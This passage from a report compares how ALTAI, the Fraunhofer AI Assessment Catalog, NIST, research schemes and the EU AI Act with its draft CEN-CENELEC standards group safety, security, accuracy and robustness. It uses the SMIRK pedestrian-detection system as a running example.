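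Fall-back plans are hard to assign to either robustness or safety. ALTAI asks whether the company has tested what the system will do after an error "of whatever origin". This could belong with robustness, because a good fall-back keeps the system working when something disturbs it, or with safety, because a fall-back prevents harm when the system can't keep working. The High-Level Expert Group on AI has put fall-back plans in both places. In ALTAI they share a subsection with reliability, but a summary on the home page of the web version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, has the heading "fall back plan and general safety".

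Company X's answer suggests that the question belongs under safety. In the 2021 plan, SMIRK would hand control to the driver whenever the safety cage rejected an image, and Borg's team expected the safety certification to cover testing of this handover. Moving that one question would make the split 12 and 9.

The team also gives the safety cage as its answer to the next two questions, which cover low-confidence outputs and systems that keep learning in use. If these questions stayed under "Accuracy and Robustness", Company X would have to describe the safety cage under both headings. Moving them too would leave 14 questions under one heading and 7 under the other.

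Conversely, one of the general safety questions would fit at least as well beside the questions on reliability. It covers how much critical decisions depend on the system's "stable and reliable behaviour", and whether the company has matched its reliability tests to that dependence.

### A division between certificates and machine learning

The team's draft answers suggest a better reason for the split than balance. Certification under the car standards would settle nine of the eleven questions on safety and security. A cybersecurity certificate would answer the question about certification and, in the team's view, make the three on exposure to attacks, protective measures and test attacks redundant. Safety certification would cover all five questions on general safety. The other two questions are about the harm that faults or attacks could cause and how long users will get security updates.

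The answers on accuracy and reliability are quite different. Company X would need a quality process for its training data and an outside party to verify the results. It would also need to repeat its tests after every retraining, because changing part of the data can affect everything the network has learned. Its engineers would record each version of the data and each training experiment so that they could reproduce the results. The car standards of 2021 offered little help with any of this, but ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, now covers some of it.

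The split would therefore roughly separate the work that Company X's certification already covers from the work its machine-learning engineers have to organise themselves. This helps when assigning the questions, but it does little for co-engineering, because Company X could answer "Safety and Security" with two separate certificates.

### Moving the risk-management questions

Borg and colleagues also wanted to move some questions into REQ2. They found that most of the accountability requirement overlapped with REQ2 or with transparency, even though the expert group had tried to remove duplicate questions after its pilot. They proposed three changes:

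- Two main questions and one sub-question on risk would move to REQ2. They ask whether the company trains its staff about risk, whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities, risks or biases, and whether such reports lead the company to revise its risk management.
- The two questions on auditing would merge with the transparency requirement.
- The rest of the risk-management subsection would get the name "Ethics and Process Management".

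REQ2 would grow to 23 main questions, so this proposal makes sense only with the split. If the risk questions went to "Safety and Security", the two halves would have 13 and 10 main questions, and accountability would shrink from eight to four. The framework would still be uneven, because accountability would become its shortest part.

The question about outside reports is also awkward to move, because such reports can fall under different requirements. A security researcher's report of a way to forge brake requests clearly belongs under "Safety and Security", but a complaint that SMIRK recognises some groups of pedestrians less well might fit better under fairness, where ALTAI already has a question about a way to report bias.

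A company can try any of this without waiting for a new edition. The expert group intended organisations to use ALTAI flexibly, selecting questions or adding their own, so Company X could regroup REQ2 on its own form. An official revision looks less likely, since the expert group has disbanded.

### Conflicts inside a requirement

A split would change how one accountability question works. The question is whether the company identifies and documents conflicts between the other six requirements, or between ethical principles, and explains its trade-offs. Read literally, the question leaves out conflicts between two subsections of the same requirement.

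Several of SMIRK's most important trade-offs are of that kind. Authentication protects brake requests but can delay them, which is a conflict between security and safety. Training a network to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Both conflicts currently fall under REQ2. After the split, the first would fall under "Safety and Security" and the second under "Accuracy and Robustness", so the question would still not cover them.

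The split would also reveal other conflicts. For example, the safety cage reduces ghost braking but lowers accuracy. This trade-off currently falls within REQ2. With two headings, it would become a conflict between requirements, and Company X would have to document it.

It would be simpler to reword the question so that it also covers conflicts within a requirement. The new wording would work under either arrangement and would cover the delayed brake request.

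### What an average hides

Suppose an assessor rates Company X on a scale from 1 to 5, giving it 1 for security, 4 for safety, and 5 for both accuracy and reliability.

| Rule | REQ2 undivided | "Safety and Security" | "Accuracy and Robustness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.75 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1 | 5 |

If the pass mark is 3, Company X passes on a single overall average, even though the brake controller might accept commands from anyone who can send it a message. When the assessment is split into two headings, Company X fails "Safety and Security" and can see roughly where the problem is.

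That result depends on the safety score, however. If safety had also scored 5, the average for "Safety and Security" would be 3, and Company X would pass despite its security score of 1. The split stops a high accuracy score from offsetting a low security score, but a high safety score can still offset it.

A minimum rule, which gives the whole requirement its lowest subsection score, exposes the weak security with or without the split. But an undivided score of 1 doesn't show which of the four subsections is weak, and improving the other three doesn't raise it. Printing all four scores avoids both problems without splitting REQ2.

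The split could also change how much these topics count in an overall score. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) presents a method that borrows ideas from automated driving, keeps all seven requirements whole and treats them as equally important. If the requirements were given equal weights, REQ2 would count for one-seventh of the total, or 14%, while its two successors would together count for two-eighths, or 25%. The split is meant to make the list more readable, but it would also make accuracy, robustness, safety and security count for considerably more, and privacy and fairness for slightly less.

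### How ALTAI's own tool scores

ALTAI's web version produces a list of recommendations and a diagram with one score for each of the seven requirements. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* page, questions on a white background describe the system, answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations, and red text marks where an organisation rates its own compliance. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) gives the rating scale as 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate").

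The diagram therefore shows how the organisation rates itself. Radclyffe and colleagues add that it is unclear how much each question contributes to the tool's final scores, or what happens to free-text answers. Users have reported scores of about 1.5, which suggests that the tool averages several ratings within a requirement. If so, averaging could hide weak security in the REQ2 score, much as it does in the invented example.

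The tool's recommendations don't follow its scores closely, so they may not reveal the weak spot. Rajamäki's team used the tool on three pilot projects in health care for older people: one for people with neurodegenerative diseases, one for physical rehabilitation at home and one for exchanging health data across borders. Taken together, the pilots scored worst on technical robustness and safety, but two received no recommendations for that requirement and the third received five. The third pilot alone may have pulled the joint score down, but the other two had no way to tell whether they also had a problem. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports a similar result in a factory setting, where the tool made no recommendations for the two requirements with the lowest scores.

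The most careful test of the tool appeared in September 2026. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud studied a Norwegian website for buying and selling used goods, which recommends products using an AI component that its owner bought ready-made. Three researchers, with backgrounds in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, practised on one requirement and discussed their difficulties, then each filled in ALTAI independently. Two senior employees of the company filled it in together.

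The four results differed widely. For transparency, one researcher's score was 0 and the company's was about 4, on a scale of 0 to 4. The assessors agreed most closely on technical robustness and safety, which mostly scored low, with about 1.5 from one researcher and between 1.0 and 1.5 from the company.

A low score of this kind may mean that the recommender was weak, but it could also reflect the assessors' lack of information. None of the researchers had seen security test results or performance evaluations, and the company's staff could not answer some questions about a product they had not built. The tool has no "don't know" option, so the assessors had to guess. Tokas and colleagues note that questions on robustness and safety are in principle easier to settle with evidence than questions on fairness, provided someone has the documents.

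Two separate scores would have helped a little here. The company's recommendations for REQ2 included protecting the system against attacks and telling users about new threats, so security was apparently part of the problem. A separate low score for "Safety and Security" would have shown this directly. But if assessors can differ by four points on the same product, giving them the documents and letting them record their doubts will improve the result more than splitting a heading.

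Tokas and colleagues recommend using ALTAI to structure discussion, not to measure trustworthiness. The expert group likewise states that the results serve only to identify areas for improvement. Tokas and colleagues would also like the tool to link each recommendation to the answers behind it, let users weight the requirements, and help them decide on trade-offs.

They also found ALTAI more suitable for critical systems that a company has built itself than for bought components. Company X built SMIRK itself, but the carmaker buys it as a finished product. If the carmaker filled in REQ2 on its own, it might have to guess about the accuracy of the neural network, though it would know more than Company X about the security of the car's internal network. Two headings would at least make it easier to give each company the part it can answer.

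### A German catalogue that already has the split

In July 2021 Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published a much longer framework with a division close to the one Borg's team suggested. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), also known as the AI Assessment Catalog, is its English edition. The framework is meant for both developers and the auditors who examine their work.

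The catalogue has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Reliability has five risk areas, and SMIRK offers an example for each:

| Risk area within reliability | Example for SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Reliability in standard cases | Recognising pedestrians in clear daylight |
| Robustness | Recognising them despite noise in the camera image |
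| Intercepting errors at model level | A safety cage that rejects unfamiliar images |
| Uncertainty | A confidence score that reflects how often the network is right |
| Control of dynamics | Staying reliable as clothes, roads or the network itself change |

This dimension is essentially "Accuracy and Robustness" with a place for the safety cage, so it partly answers the question Borg's team left open. Functional safety is a risk area in the other dimension, safety and security.

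Dangerous errors can fall on either side of the boundary. Poretschkin and colleagues' example of a serious error is an autonomous vehicle that misses pedestrians because of noise in the image. Robustness to such noise comes under reliability, even though a failure could kill someone. An adversarial pattern on a jacket is harder to place because it disturbs the input like noise but does so by design, so Company X would have to consult both dimensions.

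The catalogue's procedure matters more to the scoring problem than its headings do. For each dimension, the assessor first analyses how much protection the application needs. The work then continues separately for each risk area:

1. The assessor analyses the risks and sets objectives.
2. The assessor chooses criteria for deciding whether the application meets those objectives.
3. The developer documents measures in four groups, which cover the data, the AI component, the way the component is embedded in the wider system, and its operation.
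4. The assessor reaches an overall judgement on the risk area.

The assessor summarises the dimension only after judging each risk area, and then considers all six dimensions together in a final step. A weakness in one risk area therefore appears in a separate result. In the invented example, the assessor would judge functional safety and protection against attacks separately, so a reader could find the poor result even if the summary of the dimension were lenient. The final step is a natural place to weigh conflicts between dimensions, such as the safety cage's effect on missed pedestrians.

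All this takes space. The chapter on reliability alone is almost 30 pages, about as long as all of ALTAI. Splitting a requirement shortens each part only if the parts don't become more detailed.

Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, consider the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI that they know of, but find it cumbersome. Their main criticism is that developers must consult all six dimensions to check whether they have done everything necessary with their data. The problem is worse within the dimensions, because each of the five risk areas under reliability has its own list of data measures.

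Suppose Company X wants to add construction workers to SMIRK's training images, which included none. The new images would make the network more accurate, less dependent on familiar clothes, fairer to people who work on roads, and probably safer. This one task for one data engineer would then appear under at least three dimensions, and every further division by topic would add another place to look.

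Brajovic and colleagues instead organise the documentation by stage of work. Developers fill in four cards, on the use case, the data, the model and its operation. The team tried the cards on three applications and interviewed certification bodies while designing them. In 2021, Borg's team similarly recommended separate versions of ALTAI for the concept, development and operation of a system. Organising by stage might help the people doing the work more than splitting REQ2 would, but a manager who wants to know whether the car is secure would have to gather the answer from several cards.

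### Other ways to group the attributes

Under the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as Kuznietsov and colleagues describe it, trustworthy AI should be:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

REQ2 corresponds most closely to the first three. Under this grouping, the invented scores would appear as 5 for validity and reliability, 4 for safety and 1 for security, so the low security score would be easy to see.

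NIST also describes how its seven characteristics relate to each other, which a flat list like ALTAI does not. Validity and reliability are the basis for the other characteristics, while accountability and transparency apply to all of them. This structure suits SMIRK, since a safety argument about braking is worth little if the network can't recognise pedestrians. It is also a reason not to treat "Accuracy and Robustness" as a requirement that a company can finish and put aside, because the safety and security work depends on its results.

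*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 review of 183 publications, lists six requirements. It pairs robustness with accuracy, as Borg's team did, but it pairs security with privacy. Safety has no heading because the researchers regard it, along with reproducibility, sustainability and data governance, as an overarching aspect that underpins the requirements.

Pairing security with privacy makes sense for a company that mainly holds personal data, and it would cover the theft of SMIRK's camera recordings well. It is less suitable for the brakes. The review describes the combined requirement as protecting personal and sensitive information and preventing malicious attacks on AI models, but a forged brake request involves no personal data and doesn't touch the model. Leaving safety without a heading is also risky because, even if everyone agrees that it underpins the other requirements,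 there is no section for reporting that the car brakes when nothing is in its way.

A more recent scheme keeps REQ2 whole. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, work at a Luxembourg research institute and at RISE, the Swedish institute behind SMIRK. They start from the expert group's seven requirements and add four that the law demands: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. Technical robustness and safety remains a single requirement with four parts:

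| Part | Ways to check it |
|---|---|
| Resilience and reliability | Stress tests; monitoring for changes in the data; deliberately injected faults; back-up components |
| Robustness to attacks | Test attacks by a friendly team |
| Fall-back and fail-safe | Handover to a human after a failure |
| Accuracy and uncertainty | Comparing confidence scores with actual performance |

Fall-back plans have their own part here, so they don't have to be placed under either safety or robustness. Accuracy is handled less well because its only check is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A detector that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is too inaccurate to be trusted to brake a car.

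The single requirement also doesn't cover all of security, because access control and encryption are under privacy and data governance. Borg's team wanted to move risk questions into REQ2, but Buscemi and colleagues give risk management its own requirement.

| Scheme | Safety | Security | Accuracy and robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI (2020) | In REQ2 | In REQ2 | In REQ2 |
| Proposal by Borg's team (2021) | With security | With safety | Together |
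| Fraunhofer catalogue (2021) | With security | With safety | Together, under reliability |
| NIST framework (2023) | Separate | With resilience | Closest to "valid and reliable" |
| Six requirements (2024) | Overarching, no heading | With privacy | Together |
| Eleven requirements (2025) | With robustness, and partly under risk management | Partly with safety, partly with privacy | With safety |

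All of these schemes group accuracy with robustness, so the first half of the 2021 proposal is fairly conventional. They pair security with at least three different properties, and the right choice for the second half depends on the product. Pairing security with safety suits a machine that can injure people, while pairing it with privacy suits one that mostly handles their data.

Buscemi and colleagues also give every check two labels, which makes the choice of heading less important. One label marks the check as a test of the system or a control on how the company works. The other shows whether it concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product. A data engineer can pick out everything marked "data" without reading the whole list, which addresses much of the criticism of the Fraunhofer catalogue. ALTAI's questions could carry similar labels for safety, security,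 accuracy and robustness, with more than one where necessary. Company X could then print one list for its safety engineers and another for its security engineers, and the question about fall-back plans could appear on both.

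## How the EU AI Act and its standards divide the attributes

Unlike the voluntary ALTAI, the EU's AI Act is law. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which either have a sensitive use, such as screening job applicants, or are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while safety comes mainly under Article 9, on risk management. This division differs both from ALTAI, which puts all four attributes under one heading, and from the pairing of security with safety that Borg and colleagues suggested in 2021.

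Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, which need approval under vehicle law. SMIRK can still illustrate how the requirements fit together.

### The five paragraphs of Article 15

1. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle.
2. The European Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.
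3. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must state its accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.
4. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Back-up and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this robustness. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs.
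5. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

The cause of a disturbance determines whether paragraph 4 (robustness) or paragraph 5 (cybersecurity) applies. If a jacket happens to hide its wearer from SMIRK, that is probably a robustness problem, while a jacket designed to do so is a cybersecurity problem. Robustness in the Act is therefore narrower than in most machine-learning research, where it includes resistance to attacks.

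The three attributes share an article, but the natural reading of paragraph 1 is that a system needs an appropriate level of each. Company X therefore could not make up for weak cybersecurity with a very accurate pedestrian detector. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to cover all three.

### Safety under Article 9

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's lifecycle. The provider identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it chose in advance.

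For SMIRK, a 7% miss rate would be an accuracy figure under Article 15, while Article 9 would cover whether that rate is safe enough. This division is sensible because SMIRK's error rates meant little for safety without a hazard analysis.

Article 9 also requires providers to consider how the measures they take for different requirements affect one another. This duty covers conflicts within a single ALTAI requirement, which ALTAI's question about trade-offs leaves out. Company X would have to consider both the delay that authentication adds to braking and the pedestrians that SMIRK misses because of its safety cage.

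The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard for this process, *prEN 18228* (2026). It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. Under the draft, foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so risk management would cover the owner who switches off SMIRK's safety cage, a case that is hard to classify as either safety or security.

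### What the law leaves open

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck compare Article 15 with machine-learning research. They conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against things that disrupt a system's performance. They read paragraph 4 as corresponding to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. They also raise the difficulty that the Act's requirements apply to whole AI systems, while researchers mostly test individual models.

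A test of SMIRK's network alone would be useful evidence, but Company X would also need evidence for the radar and the rest of the system.

Tamponi and colleagues (2025) criticise the Act more directly, arguing that it gives providers little concrete direction on what robustness means or how to demonstrate it. The Act sets general duties for every kind of high-risk system and leaves technical detail to standards, but the planned standards were also too general to provide it. The paper proposes a general standard for principles and terms, more specific standards for each field, and a shared collection of test methods that providers can add to.

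Some vagueness is unavoidable, because no single test suits both a pedestrian detector and software that ranks job applicants. But this vagueness lets providers choose which disturbances to test against, and so largely choose their own robustness figures. Standards for particular fields would limit that choice, but they would still have to be written, and Europe's standards bodies are already late with the general ones.

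### How accuracy and robustness became separate standards

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which the European Commission says makes it the authorities' job to prove that a system does not comply. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate items. But JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, initially planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one "trustworthiness framework", together with logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts published by the EU-backed standards initiative StandICT.eu.

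DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page shows that work on Part 2 of the framework, "Accuracy and robustness" (prEN 18229-2), began in May 2025. That December, the committee expected to release it for public comment on 11 February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Part 1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight.

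The committee then reorganized the series. BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that by 28 May 2026, Part 1 covered only logging. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. Its list of major standards included no part on accuracy or robustness.

DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the date work began on both Part 4, "Accuracy", and Part 5, "Robustness", and lists no draft for either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector, so it is unlikely to give Company X a limit on how many pedestrians a car may fail to detect.

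Another DIN entry still has "Accuracy and robustness" as the title of Part 2, although its summary is about transparency. The old title probably stayed when the subject changed, so anyone who orders the draft for its title may get the wrong document.

These entries contain no reason for separating accuracy from robustness. The separation matches the Commission's original list and would allow one part to go ahead if the other is late, but neither is an official explanation. Accuracy and robustness will have separate requirement texts, contrary to the first half of the 2021 proposal, but they could still share a process because the same working group is responsible for both parts. Since the two often trade off, cross-references between Parts 4 and 5 would be useful. A provider could then report accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under disturbance for the same version of a model.

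### The cybersecurity draft

The cybersecurity standard is further along. The Commission reviewed a working draft in late 2025 and asked for improvements. The drafting team then began what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The new version, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), went out for comment in May 2026.

Its scope closely follows paragraph 5 of Article 15. A provider using the draft works through these steps:

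1. Describe the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection.
2. Identify vulnerabilities and threats specific to AI.
3. Decide which risks are relevant and whether they are acceptable.
4. Choose measures against each kind of attack.
5. Test the system and document the results.

The draft covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control evasion attacks, which manipulate a model's input to make it produce a mistake. Its section on adversarial testing includes choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests and making assumptions about what the attacker knows. These choices should supply the attacker model the tests need. Providers may use alternative measures if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, but must justify this in their documentation.

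The definitions of "adversarial example" and "model evasion" overlap only partly. An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation that causes very different, unwanted behaviour. Model evasion is an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on certain inputs. Wearing a jacket with a bold pattern designed to hide the wearer would be model evasion, but the change may be too large to count as an adversarial example, so a tester who looked only for small perturbations could miss it. A tiny accidental change that makes SMIRK miss someone could meet the definition of an adversarial example without involving an attack.

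The draft covers only cybersecurity problems specific to AI, though conventional cybersecurity requirements still apply. A forged brake request sent over the car's internal network is a conventional attack, so Company X could follow the whole draft without authenticating brake requests. Article 15(5) is broader and could cover this attack, because forging a request could be an attempt to alter the system's performance by exploiting a vulnerability.

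The draft also states in its introduction that it "does not establish a separate risk management system". Providers can instead take the threats and risks they find into account in the overall process for the AI system. In terms of the four meanings of "combined", safety and security have separate texts here but are supposed to share a process. This is similar to what car engineers do, and it keeps two teams from deciding separately whether the same risk is acceptable.

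The two drafts make that harder than it needs to be. A note in the cybersecurity draft associates risk with harm to an organisation, while the risk management draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". If a rival steals SMIRK's trained network, the security team would record the loss, but the risk management team could set it aside unless the theft might endanger people. Setting it aside is reasonable if someone checks for that danger. A thief could, for example, use the copy to design jackets that the network fails to recognise.

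### Tests demanded twice or by nobody

Four working groups are writing standards that could apply to a system like SMIRK. This table shows where some tests might belong. The entries for Parts 4 and 5 are guesses based on their titles.

| Test | Where it might belong |
|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians in clear daylight | Part 4 on accuracy, and prEN 18281 on computer vision |
| Missed pedestrians when the image has random specks | Part 5 on robustness |
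| Missed pedestrians after an attacker slightly alters the image | prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, and perhaps Part 5 |
| A jacket designed to hide its wearer, worn at dusk | prEN 18282 for the jacket and Part 5 for the dusk |
| A forged brake request | Conventional cybersecurity standards |
| Injuries from ghost braking | prEN 18228 on risk management |

The third test could lead to duplicate work. Suppose Part 5 required Company X to test changes of up to 4 brightness steps, and the cybersecurity standard required up to 8. Proof that the network resists the larger changes would make the smaller test unnecessary for the same images, but only if the robustness assessor accepted evidence from the cybersecurity assessment.

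The jacket at dusk is more worrying because it might not be tested at all. The robustness team might test ordinary clothes at dusk, and the security team might test the jacket in daylight. SMIRK could pass both tests and still fail to detect someone wearing the jacket at dusk, when the wearer is already hard to see. An attacker can choose the time of day, so the combination is more likely than it would be by chance.

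Risk management should catch such gaps, since Article 9 covers foreseeable risks whatever their cause. But the risk management and cybersecurity drafts don't formally depend on each other. A standard can have "normative references", which are other documents its users must apply. The cybersecurity draft has none. The risk management draft has only one, to Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework, and cites it by its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although Part 1 now covers only logging. A provider could therefore follow both drafts fully without anyone comparing the two sets of tests.

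ETUC reports that one of the committee's groups expects inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between the standards, and is using specific examples to work out which document should cover what. The committee is also preparing a report on how the standards relate. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* page, that report will contain no requirements or guidance, so it could point out a missing test but not require one.

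To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the public comment stage has a positive outcome. The committee will then deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Someone could therefore point out a missing test during the comment stage, and the first published standard could still lack it.

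### When the requirements apply

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

| Reason the system is high-risk | Articles 9 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Its use is on the list in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
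| It is a product, or a safety component of one, under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The first unit sold determines the date for the whole model, so a provider can keep selling identical units for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption is especially generous for cybersecurity, because attacks improve even when a product's design stays the same.

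The amendment does not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15 but adds two ways to avoid duplicate work. The first applies to high-risk systems that meet the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. Authorities must treat these systems as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but, according to the recitals, only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. An assessor should therefore check that the declaration covers attacks such as model evasion, not just passwords and updates.

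This route also shows that the three attributes in Article 15 are only loosely connected. A company that demonstrates cybersecurity under another law must still demonstrate accuracy and robustness under the AI Act.

The second change allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Articles 9 and 15, where product law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Doing this well could save a medical device maker from repeating a safety test, but if the Commission compares the laws' headings instead of the tests they require, it could remove a test that no other law requires.

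### How far the Act reaches cars

Annex I of the AI Act divides products into two groups. For those in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, the Act applies alongside product law. Section B includes cars, aircraft and trains, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery there. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to high-risk systems in Section B products, and these exclude Articles 9 and 15.

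Company X would therefore not have to comply directly with Article 15, even after August 2028. The Act affects cars through two vehicle laws, the regulation on vehicle approval and the General Safety Regulation. Since 27 July 2026, the Commission has had to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules under those laws for AI safety components. In the General Safety Regulation, this duty falls under the article on automated vehicles, so the approval regulation is more likely to affect a driver-assistance system like SMIRK.

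"Take into account" is a fairly weak instruction, so the Commission could copy the structure of Article 15 into vehicle law, or it could put accuracy in a braking rule and leave cybersecurity to UN Regulation 155. According to the recitals to the European Union's amendment, product laws in Section B will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The new rules for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028, but the amendment sets no such date for cars.

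Until the vehicle rules change, a carmaker has to follow both Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and the safety rules for vehicle approval. It cannot use the route through the Cyber Resilience Act, because that law excludes vehicles covered by the General Safety Regulation.

The amendment does create one direct connection between cars and Article 15. Member States may now allow companies to test high-risk AI systems from Section B products in real-world conditions, partly to check them against Articles 8 to 15. Before allowing these tests, a Member State must adopt a detailed framework for them and notify the Commission. Company X could then test its finished product against the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity before vehicle law contains any equivalent requirements.
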